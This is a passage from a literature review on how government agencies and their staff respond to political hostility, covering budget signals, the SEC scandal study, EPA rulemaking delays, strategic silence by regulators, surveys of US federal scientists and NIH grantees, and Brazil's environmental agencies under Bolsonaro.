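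Officials cannot be sure what a single budget cut means, since it may only reflect a tight year. In Carpenter's model, they revise their view as further budgets arrive, and an agency with more layers of management takes longer to respond. As a simplified illustration, not taken from Carpenter, suppose a president wants a 10% reduction in activity and each layer of management moves halfway every year toward what the layer above it believes. After three years, the first layer has reached 8.75%, but the layer below it only about 6.9%. A small office with one director and a few dozen staff has much less of this delay.

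A government can therefore change an agency's behavior with a cut too small to limit its work. Even after the money is restored, the agency may not resume its earlier work until staff believe the hostility is over, although Carpenter did not test this for agencies under long attack. Executive-branch agencies became more responsive to budget signals after 1970, which he attributes to reforms in presidential oversight.

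### A scandal that produced more work

Public criticism can also make an agency busier. In April 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, faced reports that 33 employees and contractors had regularly viewed pornography on government computers. Representative Darrell Issa charged that senior staff had done this when they should have been helping to avert the financial crisis. Some of the people involved worked in six of the SEC's 11 regional offices, but the public did not learn which six until March 2011, after a judge ordered the agency to name them.

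In *Caught with their pants down*, an early draft of their study, Blann and White thought the embarrassed offices might avoid doubtful cases, since a failed investigation would bring more embarrassment and the public would never hear of a case that an office decided not to open. Or the offices might open more cases to repair their reputation. Blann and White counted each office's new investigations of public companies in every quarter from 2008 to 2013 and compared the six embarrassed offices with the other five. Anything that affected the whole agency at once, such as a new law or a budget change, cannot explain a difference between the two groups.

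According to the summary of the finished study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?*, the six offices opened about 145% more investigations than expected in the quarter when the scandal broke, and again in the quarter after the judge's order. A typical office went from two new investigations a quarter to five. Each surge lasted about one quarter. The SEC's headquarters also more than doubled its investigations of companies in those six regions, though only the first of its two increases was statistically significant.

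The draft's figure of about 90% for the increase is probably not a large discrepancy. The draft appears to have read a coefficient of 0.9 directly as 90%. In the type of regression that Blann and White used, a coefficient of b means a change of e^b − 1, so 0.9 means an increase of about 146%. The small numbers are a better reason for caution. Each surge added 18 investigations, three at each of six offices, and 11 offices are few for this kind of comparison.

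The six offices also issued more of the enforcement releases that the SEC reserves for serious cases. These releases usually come at the end of investigations that have run for years, so the offices must have sped up cases they already had. This kind of reaction hurts companies. Earlier research found that share prices fell by a median of about 10% when companies disclosed an SEC investigation.

Increased activity was the natural response to critics who had accused the agency of doing too little. Leaver's model similarly predicts that regulators tend to be tougher when critics attack leniency. The offices were also showing their superiors that they were hard at work. Investigations were confidential, so the public could not see the increase, but the agency's leaders could see it on their internal systems, and Congress could press them about it.

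But this scandal was short, and nobody in it was trying to weaken the SEC. The offices kept their legal powers and their superiors wanted more enforcement, so a few months of hard work might reasonably have satisfied everyone who mattered. Officials under political hostility usually can't satisfy their critics this way, because critics who dislike an agency's findings won't be pleased to receive more of them. The study is therefore good evidence that embarrassment doesn't automatically cause retreat, but weak evidence about the effects of years of attack.

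### Waiting for friendlier overseers

After Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010, the EPA faced a more familiar kind of hostility. The agency's head, Lisa Jackson, testified before the House 12 times in a year, while her predecessor had appeared before Congress four times in two and a half years. Yet *Writing the Rules of the Game* (Potter 2014) points out that the agency issued more than 150 significant rules during that Congress, about as many as before. They included limits on air pollution from fracking and on greenhouse gases from new coal-fired power plants. The EPA also had a sympathetic president, so the episode fits the pattern in Kim's data, in which officials have more room to act when elected leaders disagree.

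The EPA was not unusual. Potter calculates that nearly three quarters of the more than 4,000 rules that US agencies proposed between 2000 and 2010 became law. She attributes this to the work officials do before they publish a proposal, partly in choosing one that can survive. The high success rate does not prove that agencies ignored their critics, since an agency that quietly dropped every controversial idea at the start would also have one.

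Agencies can also choose when to act. In later work, Potter analyzed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus, estimating how likely an unfinished rule was to be completed at each point in time. Rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency. The complexity of the rules did not fully explain the slowdown, so staff were probably not just taking more care. Potter argues that they were waiting for the politics to improve, and that they hurry to lock rules in when the politics are favorable.

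From outside, this delay looks like proceduralism or risk aversion. But an agency that was waiting finishes the rule when friendlier leaders arrive, while a frightened one abandons it. Even when waiting works, a safety rule protects nobody until it takes effect. Waiting also suits some kinds of work better than others. A rule on power plants is still useful four years later, but a warning about a product on sale today may be worthless by then.

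Agency staff can also use procedure to get their rules through. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), an interview about her later research, Potter found that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and plan short rulemaking periods, which makes it harder for lobbyists and other branches of government to interfere. A complicated document is therefore not always a sign of defensiveness, because complexity can also help an agency act.

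### Whether procedure slows agencies down

Many American legal scholars believe that procedure has made rulemaking so slow that agencies avoid it, which they call ossification. An agency normally makes a rule by publishing a draft, inviting public comments and then publishing a final version. From the 1970s on, the courts, Congress and the White House all added requirements to this process. If the scholars are right, critics can weaken an agency by adding procedural requirements, without cutting its budget.

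Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected every such rule that the US Department of the Interior proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990. They compared the years up to 1975 with the later years, when the extra requirements should have begun to slow rulemaking. The evidence for ossification was mixed and fairly weak, and agencies in the later period could still issue historically large numbers of rules fairly quickly. Their earlier paper, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and reached a similar result. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect weakened and could reverse as a proposal aged.

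Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, disputed their data, the period they chose and above all their standard of comparison. He suggested judging agencies by the deadlines Congress writes into law, which agencies rarely meet. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since agencies may be no slower than in 1960 and still be much slower than the law requires.

Other tests mostly support Yackee and Yackee's findings. The law review site Jotwell lists several, including a study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. Another, by Stuart Shapiro, matched US states that had different procedural hurdles and found that partisan politics affected the pace of rulemaking but procedure did not. Shapiro's result is consistent with Potter's finding that rules slow down when overseers are hostile.

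Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, studied economically significant rules from a four-year period and found that agencies finished them faster when they closely involved more types of staff. Perhaps lawyers and economists who join at the start catch problems that would otherwise force a redraft.

These studies weaken the claim that procedure always cripples an agency, but they do not test proceduralism in the sense used here. The requirements they examine were imposed from outside on many agencies, whether or not their overseers were hostile. If a director added three internal sign-offs after a bad hearing, the data would show at most a later publication date. An agency might also keep publishing on time by moving specialists from inspections to paperwork.

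### Staff who leave

The SEC scandal affected staffing more slowly. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary, the finished study used employment data largely from LinkedIn profiles and found that staffing at the six offices fell by about 5.5% after the public learned their names, as more people left and the offices hired fewer. Staffing had not fallen in the year between the first reports and the judge's order, when outsiders knew about the scandal but not which offices it involved, so applicants had no reason to avoid a particular office such as Denver.

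The 5.5% loss followed a scandal that involved less than 1% of the SEC's workforce, and nobody lost their job over it, so a threat to the careers of a whole staff might well drive out more people. But staff at the six offices could easily find work elsewhere in finance, whereas experts in a field with few other employers may stay through much worse treatment. People who think their work is under unfair attack may also stay to defend it, as some of the EPA's enforcement staff seem to have done.

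Headcounts are a poor measure of technical competence unless researchers also know who left. If an office of 50 loses its three best forensic accountants and hires three new graduates, its headcount is unchanged. Testing the theory that hostility discourages expertise requires data on length of service, specialty and the experience of replacements. Researchers would still have to separate departures caused by the hostility from planned retirements and from vacancies that a general hiring freeze kept open.

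### What the counts miss

All these measures record quantity better than quality. An SEC investigation that an office opened to impress headquarters counts the same as one it opened on good evidence. A fall in the numbers can also be misleading. Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement* (2025) notes that when trends in inspections and formal cases diverge, inspectors may be settling many violations informally, and the totals leave out these settlements. State governments also enforce federal pollution law, so pollution control as a whole might stay much the same when a federal agency does less. The states might also be doing less, but the federal figures would not show it.

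Cases that nobody opens are even harder to study. At the SEC, a tip first goes through a quick assessment, then becomes a "matter under inquiry" for up to two months, and only then may become an investigation. Researchers got data on investigations only through freedom of information requests. Data on the first two stages are not public, so outsiders cannot count the leads that a nervous manager drops at the first stage. Leaver could partly avoid this problem because a fall in a utility's costs showed when a commission had reason to act. Few other fields offer such an independent sign of what an agency should have done.

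Bodies that investigate accidents or test products may publish only a dozen reports a year, on subjects that differ greatly in difficulty. A drop from twelve reports to nine could therefore be due to chance, harder cases or fear of political attack.

The data also cannot show whether officials were ordered to leave a company alone or guessed that they should, because a director can give that order in conversation without anyone writing it down.

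## Studies of when agencies speak and when they stay silent

Political scientists have studied strategic silence using newspapers, which leave a dated record of what people said about an agency and, often, of how it replied. They collect articles in which somebody praises or criticizes the agency. They then code each opinion by hand, noting who gave it, whether it was favorable, which part of the agency's work it concerned and whether the agency answered. Finally, they use a regression to estimate which features of an opinion made an answer more likely.

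### Israel's banking regulator

*Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence* (Maor, Gilad and Bloom, 2013) applied this method to Israel's banking regulator, part of the country's central bank, for the period from 1998 to mid-2009. The regulator tended to keep silent on subjects where it generally had a strong reputation and on subjects outside its jurisdiction. It responded to opinions about its core work where its reputation was weaker or still forming.

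Reputation theory predicts this pattern. Suppose the public trusts a supervisor to keep banks solvent but doubts that it protects customers from unfair fees. Officials can ignore an accusation about solvency because few people will believe it, but if they ignore one about fees, people may take the silence as confirmation.

Maor and colleagues also expected officials to reply publicly mainly to critics who had power over the regulator and were hard to deal with in private, and found some support for this. A bank with a grievance will usually agree to talk privately because it depends on good relations with its supervisor. Regulators may therefore have privately answered some complaints that look unanswered in the newspapers.

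Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom (2015) separated denials from admissions in a follow-up covering 1996 to 2012, *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication*. When critics called the regulator too lenient, it was more likely to acknowledge a problem, although it mostly blamed others. When critics said it regulated too much, it was more likely to deny the charge.

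Politicians who want to weaken a regulator usually accuse it of overreach, so the Israeli evidence suggests that officials will argue back instead of going quiet. They may respond differently to accusations of leniency because admitting to leniency can support a request for more powers, while admitting to overreach invites the legislature to take powers away. But the evidence covers only statements. A regulator could deny overreach in the newspaper while quietly opening fewer cases, as Leaver's minimal squawk model would predict.

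### Germany's financial regulator

BaFin supervises Germany's banks, insurers and securities markets. *Regulatory agencies, reputational threats, and communicative responses* (Bach, Jugl and colleagues, 2021) found 4,312 articles that mentioned BaFin in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a leading daily, between 2002 and 2016. Of these, 710 contained an opinion about BaFin, and about two thirds of the opinions were negative. BaFin answered in 101 of the 710 articles, or 14%.

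| Feature of the article | Odds of a reply, compared with articles without it |
|---|---|
| Criticism instead of praise | 6.1 |
| Opinion about results | 1.9 |
| Opinion about following rules | 2.4 |
| Opinion about expertise | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Opinion about ethics | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Opinion from a governing party | 5.2 |
| Opinion from a present or former employee | 13.5 |

The last two rows come from a version of the analysis that separates the sources of opinion. If the other variables are set aside, the figures imply that BaFin published replies to roughly 18% of critical articles and 3% or 4% of favorable ones. The ratio of 6.1 compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so it does not mean that BaFin answered critics six times as often.

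Bach and colleagues conclude that BaFin answered criticism of qualities that were central to its mission and where its reputation was weak. They judged its reputation from the same articles. Among articles about a single quality, 71% of those about results and 65% of those about procedure were negative, compared with 50% of those about expertise. However, BaFin may have treated criticism of its results and its expertise alike, since the gap between the two estimated effects is smaller than the uncertainty around it.

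The results on politicians are more useful for studying political hostility. BaFin was much more likely to reply when an opinion came from a governing party, while opinions from citizens, experts and the media made no significant difference. Officials who feared governing politicians would probably argue only with people who could not harm them. BaFin's readiness to reply to its own staff needs a different explanation, since it tended to agree with them.

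After the 2008 financial crisis, the German government proposed a major restructuring of BaFin, which had received considerable blame. The government later dropped the plan and gave BaFin more powers. Bach and colleagues allow for differences between years in their regressions but do not report those differences, so it is unclear whether BaFin spoke more or less while the plan was pending.

The method also has a weakness, because Bach and colleagues assumed that when an article contained no reply, the journalist had asked BaFin for one and BaFin had declined. But a reporter on deadline may not have asked, or an editor may have cut the answer. Reporters probably also try harder to get a response when the critic is a minister, which would make BaFin look especially responsive to politicians. In *Taking Stock*, a review of this research, Maor answers a similar objection from scholars who think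 media practices may distort what agencies try to communicate. He points out that an agency's replies differ between areas where its reputation is strong and areas where it is weak. This is a partial answer at best, because reporters may press hardest where they think an agency is weakest.

### The glyphosate dispute

Comparing agencies that face the same accusation removes some of these problems. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. American and European regulators disagreed. Internal documents from Monsanto, which made the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, then emerged in an American lawsuit. They showed that the company had arranged studies supporting its product's safety and paid scientists to publish them. Both sets of regulators had used these studies, and legislators,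 scientists and campaigners accused the regulators of careless science and of giving in to industry.

*Strategic silence or regulatory talk?* (Rimkutė, 2020) uses published documents and interviews with officials to compare how European Union agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded to accusations up to the end of 2019. The EU agencies issued four public replies. The European Food Safety Authority also released 6,000 pages of background documents, along with raw data that companies had wanted to keep confidential, and its director described some of the accusations as "part of an orchestrated campaign". The EPA did not reply directly to specific accusations. Instead, it reviewed more studies than usual, consulted outside experts, and published a draft assessment for comment in December 2017 and a proposed decision in April 2019.

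Rimkutė had predicted this difference. In her account, the EPA's silence was a sign of confidence, because the agency was long established and Americans knew what it was for. The European agencies had to answer attacks because they were younger and national governments sometimes undermined their scientific advice.

Other interpretations are possible. The European Commission asked the European agencies to answer one of their critics, the scientist Christopher Portier, so at least one of the four replies was not entirely voluntary. The EPA did speak out in August 2019, when its head, Andrew Wheeler, publicly attacked California's "flawed program" for requiring a cancer warning on glyphosate products. The presidency had changed hands in 2017, and Rimkutė did not test whether the EPA's political appointees discouraged staff from replying. She relied on earlier research which found that concern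 for reputation shapes agencies' behavior more than their formal ties to politicians do.

The EPA's reasons for its extra reviews and consultations are also unclear. EPA officials told Rimkutė that these steps were meant to ensure transparency and scientific quality. An agency adding procedure to protect itself would give the same explanation, and the documents she describes do not show whether the EPA was doing that.

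### Central banks and asset purchases

Research links central banks' silence to contested subjects, where they are most exposed. After the 2008 crisis, many central banks bought large quantities of bonds and other assets to lower long-term interest rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. Critics objected to side effects such as higher house prices.

Braun and Düsterhöft (2025), in *Noisy politics, quiet technocrats*, tested whether central banks avoided talking about four contested subjects, house prices, exchange rates, corporate debt and climate change, while they were buying assets. They examined speeches by 18 central banks (11,243 speeches, according to Central Banking's *Climate change among issues that became ‘taboo’ during QE*) and followed the same banks over time to compare periods with and without a purchase program. As a group, the banks that were buying assets were less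 likely to talk about house prices, exchange rates and climate change. Corporate debt is not listed among the subjects they avoided.

A central bank that has just launched a huge program may have more urgent things to explain in its speeches, but a shortage of time should have reduced discussion of corporate debt too. Braun and Düsterhöft also predicted that the pattern would vary with what a bank bought and how its country's economy grew. Three of their four predictions about particular countries held up, and a shortage of time would not obviously produce those differences.

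Central banks may have been quiet about climate change because they reasonably regarded it as outside their job, rather than out of fear. The Israeli regulator also kept silent on matters outside its jurisdiction. But that alone would not explain why central banks' silence on the climate varied with whether they were buying assets.

Central bankers may also keep quiet because they might have to reverse a policy later. Maor describes research by Moschella and Pinto, which found that when US Federal Reserve officials worried more about this, they spoke less about growth and inflation, where the Fed's reputation is well established, and more about financial regulation, where its reputation was weaker. Forecasters who say less when the outlook is unclear may just be careful.

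### Telling confidence from fear

An agency may ignore a critic because officials think the accusation can't hurt them, or because they think any answer would make things worse. Newspaper readers cannot tell which reason applies. Maor also warns that silence that looks voluntary may result from political pressure. Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish these cases.

The topics an agency avoids are one clue to why it stays silent. If officials are confident, they should be quiet about work that their audiences already trust, and if they are frightened, about the work that draws the most attacks. To use this clue, researchers need a measure of the agency's reputation that does not come from the articles they analyze, such as a survey of people who deal with the agency.

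Timing could also help distinguish silence that comes from confidence from silence that comes from fear. A confident agency should stay quiet for as long as it is trusted, whereas a fearful one should go quiet when attacks begin and speak again some time after they end. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) uses Reuters news stories from 1988 to 2025 to build a daily measure of public political pressure on the Federal Reserve. The paper uses this measure to study financial markets, which respond to calls for lower interest rates by changing their expectations for roughly the next three months. Researchers could also compare it with the dates and contents of Fed speeches to test whether the Fed goes quiet under attack.

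Researchers can also check whether a silent agency continues its technical work. The EPA ignored its critics but kept publishing assessments of glyphosate, which supports Rimkutė's reading. Confidence would be an unlikely explanation if an agency's reports had also stopped or their conclusions had become vague, because a confident agency gains nothing by hiding the work its reputation rests on.

Internal records may be the best evidence. Maor notes that keeping a whole organization silent is difficult. Managers usually have to centralize contact with outsiders, write rules about what staff may not discuss and punish those who break them. These rules leave documents behind. An agency that has been ordered to stay silent needs much the same rules, however, so researchers would need to find out who asked for them, usually by talking to staff.

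### Replies to critics and technical findings

Most of this evidence concerns financial regulators and central banks criticized in the press. Bach and colleagues hesitate to extend their findings beyond financial regulation. None of the studies follows an agency through a campaign to abolish it, and officials who answer a hostile newspaper column may behave differently when their jobs are at stake.

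Answering a critic also differs from publishing a technical finding. A bank supervisor that ignores a critical newspaper column can still inspect banks, whereas a testing body produces little besides its findings. For a testing body, the silence that matters most is a decision not to issue a warning. Studies of replies would miss it because an unissued warning never becomes an article to code. The halt to the US AI center's reports would appear in such data only through articles about the halt.

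Pressure can also affect the findings that agencies publish. In a European Central Bank working paper, Kempf and her co-authors (2021) compared research on quantitative easing by central bank economists with research by academics. The central bank papers reported larger effects on output and inflation, and their abstracts used more positive language. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output later had better careers. A survey also found that the banks' managers were substantially involved in producing research.

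The pressure in this case came from employers who had adopted the policy, not from hostile politicians. That pressure may not explain the whole gap, since central bank economists may understand their own programs better, and people who believe in a policy may be more likely to work for the institution that runs it. Counting published papers would not have revealed the gap, which became visible only because academics could study the same question with public data on output and inflation. Outsiders can rarely do this when an agency's tests depend on confidential data or on access that companies grant only to the government.

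## Surveys, interviews and experiments with officials

Officials usually know whether they kept quiet out of confidence, out of fear or under orders, so researchers can ask them. But frightened people are less likely to answer, and those who do may describe themselves as braver than they were. Most of the evidence comes from scientists in the US government, university researchers whose grants politicians attacked, and civil servants in Brazil.

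### US federal scientists in 2018

In early 2018, a year into Donald Trump's first presidency, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and Iowa State University emailed a questionnaire to 63,248 people at 16 federal agencies. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reports that 4,211 people, or 6.67%, answered. The paper concentrates on the agencies with the higher response rates.

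| Agency | Political interests hinder science-based decisions | Money and staff time have moved away from contentious work | Avoided climate change without an order to | Agency follows its scientific integrity policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 83% | 65% | 31% | 46% |
| Interior Department (parks, wildlife and geology) | 58% | 57% | 26% | 76% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 48% | 47% | 5% | 87% |
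| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 42% | 28% | 16% | 79% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 32% | 20% | Not asked | 80% |

The answers differed greatly among the five agencies, although all had the same president. At the EPA, 60% of respondents named the influence of political appointees as one of the greatest barriers to science-based decisions, compared with 10% at the FDA, where many praised their commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, for his interest in the science. An agency's head may therefore strongly affect how much of a president's hostility reaches staff. But the White House was also more hostile to climate and pollution policy than to drug approval, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

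The climate question comes close to measuring anticipatory compliance. At the EPA, 31% agreed that they had avoided the subject "though I was not explicitly told to", and 34% disagreed. But the question covered both avoiding work on climate change and avoiding the phrase. A scientist who writes "changing weather patterns" and continues her research has given up much less than one who drops the research.

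Most respondents outside the EPA said their agency followed its scientific integrity policy, which is meant to protect scientists' work from interference. Goldman and colleagues think respondents were thinking of their career colleagues rather than political appointees. In each of the five agencies, 64% to 74% agreed that their direct supervisor supported scientists who took defensible but contentious positions.

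The share of EPA respondents to the survey who disagreed that they could voice concerns without fear of retaliation rose from 24% in 2015 to 44% in 2018. But the number who disagreed fell by half, from 382 to 191, because only about 430 people answered the question in 2018, compared with about 1,600 in 2015. The percentages could overstate the rise in fear if contented staff were more likely to stop answering, or understate it if frightened staff were. Some officials at the EPA and two other agencies told staff not to take part, although the EPA's leadership encouraged them to.

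At the FDA, fear of retaliation was higher in 2006 (36%) than in 2018 (22%). Goldman and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as representative of federal scientists. The differences between agencies are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves, though they too could be distorted if different kinds of people responded at different agencies.

### Researchers whose grants Congress attacked

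Politicians can also attack research without stopping it. In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey proposed canceling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behavior. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. That October a congressional staffer mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant on the list, defended them all and canceled none.

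Two to three years after the controversy, Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers and then sent a questionnaire to all 162 people involved, of whom 82 replied.

About half of respondents (51%) had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of later applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7% had recast their studies to be less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities. A further 17%, or about 14 people, had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four had changed their careers. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

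About 10% said the attack had strengthened their commitment to finish their research and publicize it, and some considered it an honor to be on the list. These researchers also censored themselves, so defiance and caution can coexist, and a survey of attitudes alone would miss the caution.

Over half of the respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behavior, but only a third thought their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that respondents felt safe because they had censored themselves. All but eight had applied to the NIH again.

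Rewording the applications made the projects harder to find in the NIH's public database of grants, though most of the researchers thought it was harmless. Some NIH staff had recommended the changes, and a few researchers said staff even suggested a different project. Anticipatory compliance can therefore spread from an agency to the outside experts it relies on, even while the agency publicly defends them.

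Kempner's respondents were not government officials, and she had no comparison group of researchers who were not on the list. Scientists adjust their proposals to what funders want, so her respondents might have dropped some of these studies anyway. She found no sign that tenure or seniority distinguished those who censored themselves from those who felt emboldened, but with 82 people she could have detected only a large difference.

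### How resistance gave way in Brazil

The best evidence on how years of hostility affect staff comes from Brazil's federal environmental agencies, which inspect land, fine people who break environmental law and manage protected areas. The agencies employed about 3,000 career civil servants, who had won their jobs through competitive exams and were hard to dismiss. The staff had active unions and a strong sense of mission. Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in January 2019, had campaigned against the agencies. In his first year the government cut the climate policy budget by 95% and the inspection budget by more than 20%.

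In *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance*, Bersch and Lotta (2023) interviewed more than 100 federal officials in 2021, including many from these agencies, to reconstruct what had happened. At first, many senior posts were empty and the new managers did not know the rules, so officials could block an instruction by saying that the law did not allow it. "They used to be afraid," one official recalled of the managers. Other officials passed reports to organizations that could sue the government, wrote anonymous articles or worked slowly.

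The environment minister, Ricardo Salles, was a lawyer who had faced similar resistance in the São Paulo state government. He began changing the rules that staff relied on. Much of Brazil's environmental regulation consists of decrees and agency policies that need no vote in Congress. In a report that Bersch and Lotta cite, the Brazilian Climate Observatory counted more than 600 important changes, many of which required only the minister's signature. One change required inspectors to get approval from a committee of political appointees, mostly from the military, before fining anyone.

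From March 2019 the ministry also banned staff from giving interviews or publishing documents. Staff responded by acting together. When a manager threatened an official for entering information in the agency's records, all her colleagues entered it at once, so that the manager would have had to punish everyone.

Leaders then began targeting individual employees. In May 2020 they prohibited staff from posting on their own social media accounts, and they opened disciplinary cases more freely. The number of cases more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, when the ministry opened 103. That was only about one for every 30 employees, but even a case with thin evidence took up the accused's time and left them with legal fees, and colleagues could see what had happened. One official told Bersch and Lotta that staff now had to watch what they did and even what they thought. A tenth of the ministry's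 civil servants left in 2020 alone.

Tenure made these officials difficult to dismiss, but managers could still move them to another office, take away their senior posts or leave them with nothing to do. Political appointees ran the human resources department, the ethics committee and the internal affairs office, so an official with a complaint about a manager had to take it to the manager's allies. In one case, a manager gave an official no duties, desk or chair for two years and then had him dismissed for not working.

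The methods spread beyond the environmental agencies. In 2021 the government required political appointees to evaluate research by IPEA, its economic research institute, before publication. The federal audit body issued a note forbidding civil servants to post political opinions online. A court later overturned the note, but Bersch and Lotta report that it still had a chilling effect on the audit body's work.

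Findings about agencies under attack can depend on when the research is done. A researcher visiting the Brazilian agencies in mid-2019 would have found resourceful officials defending their work, but two years later many of the same people were afraid to send an email. Clean-air enforcement at the EPA also held up for months under Reagan's appointees before it fell.

Bersch and Lotta had to rely on memory for much of this, since they held all their interviews in 2021. They looked for officials who had resisted and asked each one to suggest others (snowball sampling). This is a sensible way to reach frightened people, but it tends to find people who know and agree with each other. Their study can therefore show how resistance failed but not how many officials resisted. The dated orders and disciplinary records are more reliable evidence of the sequence of events than the interviews.

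Dias and Schapiro (2026), in *Resisting democratic backsliding from within the state*, give the resistance more credit. They argue that it was meaningful because several institutions, some outside the president's control, had overlapping authority over Brazil's environment. Bersch and Lotta agree that the courts and Congress blocked some of the president's plans. Salles eventually lost his post, largely because severe deforestation had led to sanctions that hurt farmers. The two accounts are compatible if outside institutions limited the damage after staff inside the ministry had lost.

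### Fear and resignation

Newspaper studies measure strategic silence, in which an agency's leaders choose not to answer a critic. Silence inside an agency is different because it depends on whether each employee tells a manager that something is wrong. Staff silence can also damage technical competence while the agency continues to publish. For example, if a junior engineer notices that a test is faulty and says nothing, the agency may publish a wrong result.

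Psychologists distinguish defensive silence, in which employees withhold what they know because they fear the consequences, from acquiescent silence, in which they withhold it because they think speaking would change nothing.

Story, Lotta and Tavares (2023) interviewed 25 of Brazil's environmental officials in late 2021 and early 2022 for *(Mis)Led by an Outsider*. Before Bolsonaro took office, 23 of them had openly resisted government policies, for example by signing manifestos or talking to the press. Some now avoided email and telephones for fear of retaliation, and others had stopped caring. One said that the new managers "ended my desire to work".

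Story and colleagues then tested the pattern in a survey of staff at the ministry's headquarters. Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement with statements, including some about whether their supervisor was typical of the organization. Story and colleagues treated a supervisor who seemed untypical as an outsider.

Each extra point on the outsider scale went with 0.23 points more defensive silence and 0.17 points more acquiescent silence. The predicted difference between the two ends of the scale is only about 0.9 points for defensive silence and 0.7 for acquiescent silence. The supervisor's outsider score, together with age, gender and race, explained about 6% of the variation in defensive silence and 5% in acquiescent silence.

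The supervisor's behavior mattered more. A one-point increase in abuse, such as rudeness or the silent treatment, was associated with 0.33 points more defensive silence. The same increase in employees' detachment from their jobs was associated with 0.35 points more acquiescent silence. Story and colleagues calculated that abuse accounted for 0.07 of the 0.23 effect on defensive silence, and detachment for 0.05 of the 0.17 effect on acquiescent silence. That leaves about 70% of each effect unexplained.

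The survey gives a milder picture than the interviews. Average scores for defensive and acquiescent silence were 2.57 and 2.44, slightly below the middle of the scale, so the typical respondent leaned toward denying keeping quiet. The interviewees, many of them former activists, may have lost more than their colleagues. The most frightened staff may also have avoided or abandoned the survey, since only 255 of the 405 people who returned it had completed it. Nobody knows how many people received it, because the interviewees passed the link to coworkers.

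Causation might also run the other way, since an employee who has already withdrawn from her work may come to see any supervisor as an outsider. Story and colleagues collected all the answers at one time, so they could not check which came first. The survey also did not ask where supervisors had come from, and an appointee with expertise might not count as an outsider. The survey is therefore better evidence about bad managers than about political appointment itself.

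Fear and resignation usually occurred together in the survey (their correlation was 0.64), but the distinction is still useful. A change of government could quickly remove the reason for defensive silence, while resigned employees may need to see somebody act on a warning before they give another. Story and colleagues leave open how long the effects last.

### Who speaks up and who leaves

Silence could also spread because outspoken staff leave. Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, examined this possibility with a 2017 survey of Brazilian federal officials. Michel Temer was then president. He had taken over after Congress impeached his predecessor, and his approval rating had fallen to 3% in some polls. About 1,700 people completed the relevant questions.

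Schuster and colleagues asked respondents how often they would object, resign or commit sabotage if management insisted on a policy they were convinced would seriously harm society. Sabotage meant acting in secret, for instance by not carrying out the policy, persuading colleagues not to, or informing the media. They also measured how public-spirited each respondent was, using 16 statements such as "I am prepared to make sacrifices for the good of society".

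| Response to a harmful policy | Share who would do it often or always | Effect of one extra point of public spirit, on a frequency scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Try to persuade management to stop | 64% | +0.7 |
| Resign | 34% | +0.5 |
| Sabotage | 24% to 38%, depending on the method | +0.2 |

Officials who were more public-spirited were thus more willing to do all three, especially to speak up. This is a problem for an agency under prolonged attack, because the people most willing to object are also the most willing to leave. Among those who would often resign, 79% would also often object, compared with 56% of the rest.

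If everyone who said they would often resign had done so, the share of the remaining staff who would often object would have fallen from 64% to 56%. Most of those who stayed would still have said they were willing to speak. Departures alone therefore cannot explain the silence that Brazilian officials described a few years later. Most of it must have come from people who stayed and stopped talking, unless their stated intentions were a poor guide from the start.

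Officials who thought they could easily lose their jobs were less willing to commit sabotage, as were those whose managers supervised them closely. Neither group was significantly less willing to object openly or resign. Job security may therefore protect hidden resistance more than open criticism. This fits what later happened at the environmental agencies, where tenured staff stopped speaking out.

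Only 15% of the officials Schuster and colleagues contacted answered the survey, and fewer than half of those completed the questions on sabotage and motivation. People who answered early did not score higher than those who needed several reminders, as we would expect if especially public-spirited people had been more eager to take part. This is reassuring about response bias, but it doesn't show how people who never replied would have answered. The survey also came before Bolsonaro's presidency, so it records what officials expected of themselves before the most severe pressure began.

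### Experiments on resistance

People may exaggerate their willingness to resist, or hide it from a government that might be reading their answers. A list experiment reduces both problems. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. The first group sees a few harmless statements, and the second sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I would ignore an order that undermined democracy". Respondents say only how many statements apply to them, so nobody reveals an answer to the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.1, about 60% of the second group agreed with the sensitive statement.

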